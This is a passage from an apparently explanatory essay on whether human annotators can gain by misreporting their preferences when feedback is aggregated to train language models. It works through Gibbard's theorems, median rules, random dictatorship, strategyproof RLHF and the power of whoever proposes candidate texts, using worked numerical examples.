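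Such limits would apply to everyone, so setting them is a collective choice. A company might allow personalisation of style only, style and opinions, or anything legal, and users could rank these three policies in any order. Boehmer and colleagues report that Fish and colleagues also used their method to produce five statements representing the US population's views on chatbot personalisation. Such a slate can show a company the range of opinion, but the company still has to choose one policy.

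## Can people still gain by misreporting their preferences over generated text?

The methods described so far treat people's reports as truthful. But an annotator who knows how a developer will use her report may get a result she prefers by misreporting her preferences. In the running example, annotator 2 claimed to like c best so that a would not win. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* calls this manipulation, purely as a technical term. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that with three or more possible winners, any rule that chooses a winner from rankings without using chance either always picks one particular voter's favorite or sometimes rewards misreporting. With generated text, however, people can send much richer reports than rankings, the set of outcomes can be infinite, and the model can use chance to choose its answer.

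### Ratings, critiques and free text

Letting people submit richer reports than rankings does not solve the problem of misreporting, because Allan Gibbard's 1973 theorem applies to those reports too. Vlek (2009), in *Allan Gibbard*, explains that the theorem concerns game forms, which give each person a set of possible messages and return one outcome for every combination of messages. A message can be a ranking, a score out of ten, a paragraph of criticism or a rewritten draft. A message is dominant for someone if, whatever the others send, no other message would get her a result she likes better.

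Gibbard proved that if a game form has at least three possible outcomes, and everyone has a dominant message whatever their preferences, then one person is a dictator, who can force any of those outcomes by choosing a suitable message. Electowiki's *Gibbard's theorem* gives voting by grades as an example of a system the theorem covers.

Suppose three annotators rate responses a, b and c from 0 to 10, and the response with the highest total wins. Annotator 2 prefers b to c and c to a. She should give b 10 and a 0, but her best rating for c depends on the other two annotators' ratings. If their ratings add up to 12 for a, 0 for b and 5 for c, then b cannot win, and she must give c more than 7 to stop a from winning. If they add up to 0 for a, 9 for b and 12 for c, she must give c less than 7 for b to win.

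With only two responses, her dominant message would be to give 10 to the one she prefers and 0 to the other, however slight her preference. Whether that is dishonest depends on what the ratings are supposed to mean, and Vlek points out that a game form does not specify which message is honest.

The Habermas Machine, which turns opinions, rankings and critiques into one statement, is also a game form if we fix its random choices in advance. A participant might exaggerate her opinion to pull the statement towards her side, and how far she should go depends on what the others write. If participants could have any preferences over the possible statements, the only way to ensure that each always has a message that is best whatever the others write would be to let one participant dictate the statement.

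Gibbard's proof uses Arrow's theorem. He assumes that everyone has a dominant message for each ranking they might hold, and sends it. To compare two outcomes, x and y, he moves both to the top of everyone's ranking without changing their relative order, puts all the other outcomes below them in a fixed order, and checks whether x or y wins. The result depends only on how people rank x against y, so these comparisons satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Gibbard showed that they also form a ranking and respect unanimity. By Arrow's theorem there is a dictator, and the same person is a dictator in the original game form.

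### Infinitely many possible texts

In 1990, Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg proved that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem still holds when the set of outcomes is infinite and preferences are continuous. The theorem therefore holds even if people always value similar texts similarly.

Their proof uses option sets. A person's option set contains every outcome she could bring about by changing her report while the others keep theirs. Wojtowicz and colleagues explain that a strategyproof rule in effect offers each person a menu that her report cannot change, then picks her favourite from it.

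These menus have to be consistent with one another, so the annotators can share little control over the outcome. Suppose annotator 1 ranks the responses acb, and her report leaves annotator 2 a menu of a and b. Annotator 2 ranks them cba, so the rule picks b. If annotator 1 had instead named c as her favourite, the two would have agreed, and a rule that respects such agreement would have picked c. She prefers c to b, so she would gain by misreporting. The full proof for two people shows that one person's report must leave the other either every outcome the rule can produce or only one.

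Infinite sets of alternatives do create a separate problem. In 1977, Ehud Kalai and Eitan Muller studied choice rules that respect unanimity and choose consistently from different menus. They found that such a rule can be strategyproof and non-dictatorial on exactly the domains where a non-dictatorial social welfare function can satisfy Arrow's other conditions. Busetto and Codognato (2009), in *Characterization of Domains Admitting Strategy-Proof and Non-Dictatorial Social Choice Functions*, show that this equivalence can fail when there are infinitely many alternatives.

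In their counterexample, people can hold only two rankings, one of which has no best alternative, such as a ranking that always prefers the longer of two texts, with no length limit. A social welfare function that returns this ranking unless everyone holds the other one satisfies Arrow's other conditions. But when everyone prefers longer texts, there is no best text to pick, so no choice rule can respect unanimity, even if everyone is honest.

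Busetto and Codognato offer two repairs. The first requires single-peaked preferences in which everyone has an actual favourite. The second lets the rule choose only from finite menus, which restores Kalai and Muller's result in full. Developers can only sample finitely many responses, so they already meet the second condition, but it does not protect them from manipulation if people can rank the sampled responses in any order.

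### Medians

Structure in preferences can remove the incentive to misreport. Conitzer and colleagues describe three evaluators whose honest ratings of a response are 3, 6 and 6. If the developer uses the average, the result is 5, and the first evaluator can bring it down to 4, closer to her own view, by reporting 0. If the developer uses the median, the result is 6 whatever she reports, because the other two ratings are 6.

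Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that medians are strategyproof for any single-peaked preferences, and that the designer can add phantom votes at fixed positions without giving anyone a reason to misreport. Two phantom ratings of 4, for example, would bring the evaluators' median down to 4.

However, Conitzer and colleagues' example assumes that evaluators care only about the rating itself, and annotators may care more about which response the model gives. Suppose three annotators rate responses *a* and *b*, and the response with the higher median rating wins. The first annotator's honest ratings are 6 for *a* and 5 for *b*. The other two rate *a* at 3 and 9, and *b* at 8 and 7. The medians are 6 for *a* and 7 for *b*, so *b* wins. If the first annotator instead reports 10 for *a* and 0 for *b*, the medians become 9 and 7, and her preferred response, *a*, wins.

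Medians can also prevent people from gaining by misreporting when texts vary in several qualities. Suppose one annotator wants two paragraphs with no examples, another wants six paragraphs with two examples, and a third wants ten paragraphs with ten examples. Taking the median of each quality separately gives six paragraphs with two examples. Such rules, which Kim Border and James Jordan studied in 1983, are strategyproof if people judge each quality separately, so that an annotator's preferred number of examples does not depend on the number of paragraphs.

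But people often care about how qualities fit together. If the third annotator mainly wants one example per paragraph, she gains by asking for two paragraphs instead of ten, because she then gets two paragraphs with two examples. Her preferences could still be continuous and convex (convex roughly means she likes a blend of two texts at least as much as the one she likes less). Lin Zhou proved in 1991 that if people may have any continuous and convex preferences, every strategyproof rule whose possible outcomes include a two-dimensional region is a dictatorship.

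A rule that takes the median separately for each topic can also select a text that breaks a constraint. Suppose an answer can have at most 100 words across three topics, and each of three annotators wants 50 words on a different two of them. The median is 50 words for every topic, which adds up to 150. *Strategy-Proof voting on Compact Ranges* (Barberà, Massó and Serizawa, 1998) extends Border and Jordan's results to spaces of alternatives with restrictions like this one. The strategyproof rules are still generalised medians, but they must also satisfy the intersection property, which keeps the result feasible.

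### Letting chance decide

*Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) describes two ways to combine voting with chance that are strategyproof, meaning that people never gain by misreporting their preferences. The first, called random dictatorship, draws one ballot at random and picks its first choice. The second draws two alternatives at random and takes a majority vote between them.

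He assumed that there are finitely many alternatives and that people submit rankings without ties, and proved that every strategyproof scheme is a random mixture of schemes that each either depend on only one voter's ranking or can only choose between two fixed alternatives. If there are at least three alternatives and the scheme must never pick one that everybody ranks below another, it must draw a voter at random, not necessarily with equal chances, and pick that voter's top choice.

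Random dictatorship never chooses a compromise that is nobody's favourite. In the earlier compromise example, each annotator ranked the three-sentence response m second. Suppose each values their favourite at 10, m at 9 and the other two responses at 1 and 0. Random dictatorship then gives each annotator an expected value of about 3.7, while always choosing m gives each of them 9. Gibbard proved that a strategyproof scheme must be an ordinary dictatorship if it never returns a lottery when another lottery is better for everyone.

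Allowing ties adds a few more strategyproof rules. Under one such rule, a second person chooses among the alternatives the dictator likes best, such as several paraphrases of one answer. Gibbard did not think this made the rule acceptable, because the second person has no influence when the dictator has a single favourite.

Maximal lotteries do not belong to this small family, so they must sometimes reward misreporting. Suppose 30 annotators rank the responses abc, 50 rank them bca and 40 rank them cab. The maximal lottery gives a, b and c probabilities of 33.3, 50 and 16.7 per cent. If one of the 30 reports bac instead, a's lead over b falls from 20 votes to 18, which changes the probabilities to 33.9, 50.8 and 15.3 per cent. Her least favourite response, c, loses probability to both a and b, so she is better off under any utilities consistent with her ranking.

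Letting people send richer messages does not change this much. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) extended Gibbard's result to procedures with any finite sets of messages. Electowiki credits Aanund Hylland with extending Gibbard's original theorem to procedures that use chance. Hylland showed in 1980 that even if people report utilities instead of rankings, random dictatorship is the only strategyproof and unanimous procedure when there are at least three alternatives.

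### Training on strategic feedback

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who care about the final policy. Each has a linear utility function and chooses between responses according to the Bradley–Terry model, but a strategic annotator answers as if her utility function had different weights.

They show that existing methods reward misreporting. In one example, annotator 1 cares only about accuracy and annotator 2 only about warmth. Response a scores 0.5 on both, and response b scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on warmth. A developer who maximises total utility picks a, because its total is 1 and b's is 0.75. Annotator 1 then gets a utility of 0.5. If she answers as if she disliked warmth as much as she likes accuracy, a's apparent total falls to 0.5 while b's stays at 0.75. The developer then picks b, which gives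 her a utility of 0.75. A similar misreport works against a method that maximises the utility of the worst-off annotator.

Even one strategic annotator can make a much worse response win. In a simplified version of their example, ten annotators each give accuracy a weight of 0.1, and an eleventh gives warmth a weight of 1. Response a has 9.9 units of accuracy. Response b has 0.1 units of warmth and 10 units of headings, which nobody cares about. The true totals are 9.9 for a and 0.1 for b. But if the eleventh annotator answers as if she cared only about headings, with a weight of 1, b's apparent total rises to 10 and b wins. This works because the developer lets one person claim a preference ten times as strong as anyone else's. A tighter limit on each person's weights would prevent this particular result.

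Their main theorem is that, with k annotators, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable total utility. Suppose five annotators each have a favourite response, worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. The shared choice has a total utility of 4.95, but random dictatorship always picks a favourite, which has a total of 1. Assuming linear utility does not help, because each response can have its own dimension in the embedding.

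Their proof for methods that use chance leaves out some strategyproof rules. For instance, one annotator could name two responses and the developer could toss a coin between them, which would pick the shared choice half the time in this example. The conclusion still holds, because if each annotator had many private favourites that she liked slightly more than the shared choice, nobody would name it.

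Kleine Buening and colleagues also propose a method based on medians. The developer estimates each annotator's weights from that annotator's comparisons, takes the median weight for each quality, and trains the policy to maximise utility under those medians, using cautious estimates where the data are uncertain. They assume that the policy can raise or lower the average level of each quality without affecting the others. The best policy then pushes a quality as high as possible if its median weight is positive and as low as possible if it is negative. This amounts to a majority vote on whether to have more or less of each quality, so no annotator has a reason to lie if the developer knows the reported weights exactly.

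In practice, the developer has to estimate the weights, and errors leave some room for manipulation. The upper bound on an annotator's gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons she makes. Her comparisons must also cover all the policies that her answers might bring about, not just the best one. The assumption about separate qualities is harder to meet, since adding detail usually makes a text longer.

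Kleine Buening and colleagues also claim that the method approaches the highest achievable total utility as annotators and comparisons are added in the right proportions. Their proof relies on the median weight approaching the average weight, which does not happen if preferences are lopsided. If 60 per cent of annotators give humour a weight of −1 and 40 per cent give it +4, the average is +1 but the median is −1. The method then removes as much humour as it can, however many annotators take part. The median prevents exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel, so it also ignores strong preferences that are sincere.

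### Voting on one query at a time

Wojtowicz and colleagues find a larger family of strategyproof rules by assuming that every query has two possible answers. The developer works out which answer each person would prefer and holds a separate vote on each query. Switching support to an answer must never make that answer less likely, and an answer that everyone prefers must win. Simple majority voting meets both conditions, so nobody needs to be a dictator.

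This is strategyproof because each person's total utility is the sum of her utilities from each query. Voting against her preference on one query can only make that query's result worse for her and cannot improve the result of another. Two queries have four possible combinations of answers, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem would apply if people could rank these combinations in any order. Adding up utilities rules out some rankings, such as the ranking of someone who wants headings in one answer only if the other has them too.

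The assumption that utility is linear in an embedding lets the developer replace all these votes with a single model. Under that assumption, a model's effect on everyone's utility depends only on its impact, a list of numbers summarising how its choices differ on average from random ones. For any achievable impact, some setting of the model's parameters produces it or comes arbitrarily close. The model then gives each person the same average utility as the votes would, although its answer to an individual query may differ from the vote's result. The developer also has to know which queries users will send.

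The guarantees depend on both assumptions. If a query has three answers and people can rank them in any order, the original theorem applies to that query again. If the embedding leaves out something people care about, the guarantees hold only for the approximate preferences it can represent.

Voting separately on each question can also leave everybody worse off. Suppose three annotators each have a different rare allergy, and they vote on whether the model should mention the allergen in each of three recipes, one for each allergy. The person with the allergy values the warning at 3, and the other two each lose 1 from having to read it, so every warning is voted down two to one. But if the model gave all three warnings, each person would gain 3 from one and lose 2 from the others. The rules that Wojtowicz and colleagues call unanimous can still produce this outcome, because they only have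 to give people what they want when all their preferences are identical.

They also show that standard RLHF can be strategyproof in an idealised case where honest annotators always choose the answer they prefer, the training queries match the ones users send, and the model gives answers as often as its scores predict. The model then serves people as well on average as a procedure that picks a random annotator for each query and copies her choice. This does not contradict Kleine Buening and colleagues, whose examples concern methods that choose a policy by maximising a measure of everyone's estimated utility. The result no longer holds exactly if honest annotators make random errors, because someone who would honestly choose an answer 73 per cent of the time can gain by choosing it every time.

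Random dictatorship also belongs to this family of rules. It can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the possible total utility when a small group has a very strong preference and almost everyone else has a weak preference the other way. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that the loss was limited in data on kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems, which had no such extreme conflicts. They estimated people's preferences from recorded choices, so these results do not show how people behave when they have a reason to lie.

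### Do many responses and many annotators make manipulation harmless?

Dai and Fleisig consider strategyproofness less pressing when there are very many alternatives and the output is a score. Their view has some merit, because the theorems show only that people can sometimes gain by misreporting, and Vlek lists ignorance and integrity among the reasons they may not do it. Paid annotators may also care little about the finished model's output. If 1,000 people rate a response and one lowers her rating from 3 to 0, the average falls by 0.003.

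A large number of responses can make manipulation more effective. Bradley–Terry training with unrestricted scores ranks responses by Borda score. Suppose x and y are the leading responses out of 100, and an annotator likes x best and y second best. She adds one point to x's lead if she reports honestly, but 99 points if she puts y last, enough to cancel out 99 honest annotators who rank y just above x.

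To bury y, she only has to guess that it is x's main rival. Conitzer and colleagues note that voters may have less incentive to manipulate when they know little about one another's preferences or the voting rule. They add that a designer often can't guarantee that voters will stay uninformed, just as secrecy often can't guarantee computer security.

An individual annotator can still have considerable influence. In ordinary RLHF, often only one person judges each comparison, and a handful of people may supply all the data on an unusual topic. People who share a view also have the same reason to exaggerate, even if they never coordinate. If 200 of the 1,000 raters lower their ratings from 3 to 0, the average falls by 0.6. A large panel therefore protects much better against one dishonest person than against a faction, which is the greater concern on most political questions.

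### Who proposes the texts?

Even if every annotator is honest, whoever chooses the candidate responses can influence the result. For example, adding paraphrases of a response can split its support or, under the Borda rule, help it win.

In 2001, Bhaskar Dutta, Matthew Jackson and Michel Le Breton studied elections in which candidates choose whether to stand. They proved that with at least three potential candidates, any voting rule that respects unanimity and has no dictator will sometimes let a losing candidate get a result they prefer by withdrawing. When the candidates are texts, the people who sample, write or filter them often care which one wins, and they can add or withdraw as many as they like. If the annotators write the proposals, their drafts are part of their strategies, so Gibbard's 1973 theorem already covers the whole procedure.

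Even when a voting rule gives voters no reason to lie, the proposer can still have great power over the outcome. Suppose five annotators have favourite lengths of 40, 60, 150, 300 and 900 words, and each prefers whichever text is closer to their favourite length. The median favourite is 150 words, but if the proposer offers only texts of 600 and 900 words, the 600-word text wins by four votes to one.

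In the running example, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, so if each vote is between just two options, whoever chooses the pair also chooses the winner. Drawing the pair at random, as in Gibbard's second scheme, prevents any one person from making that choice. But if the pairs come from a language model, its sampling probabilities determine which responses ever face a vote.
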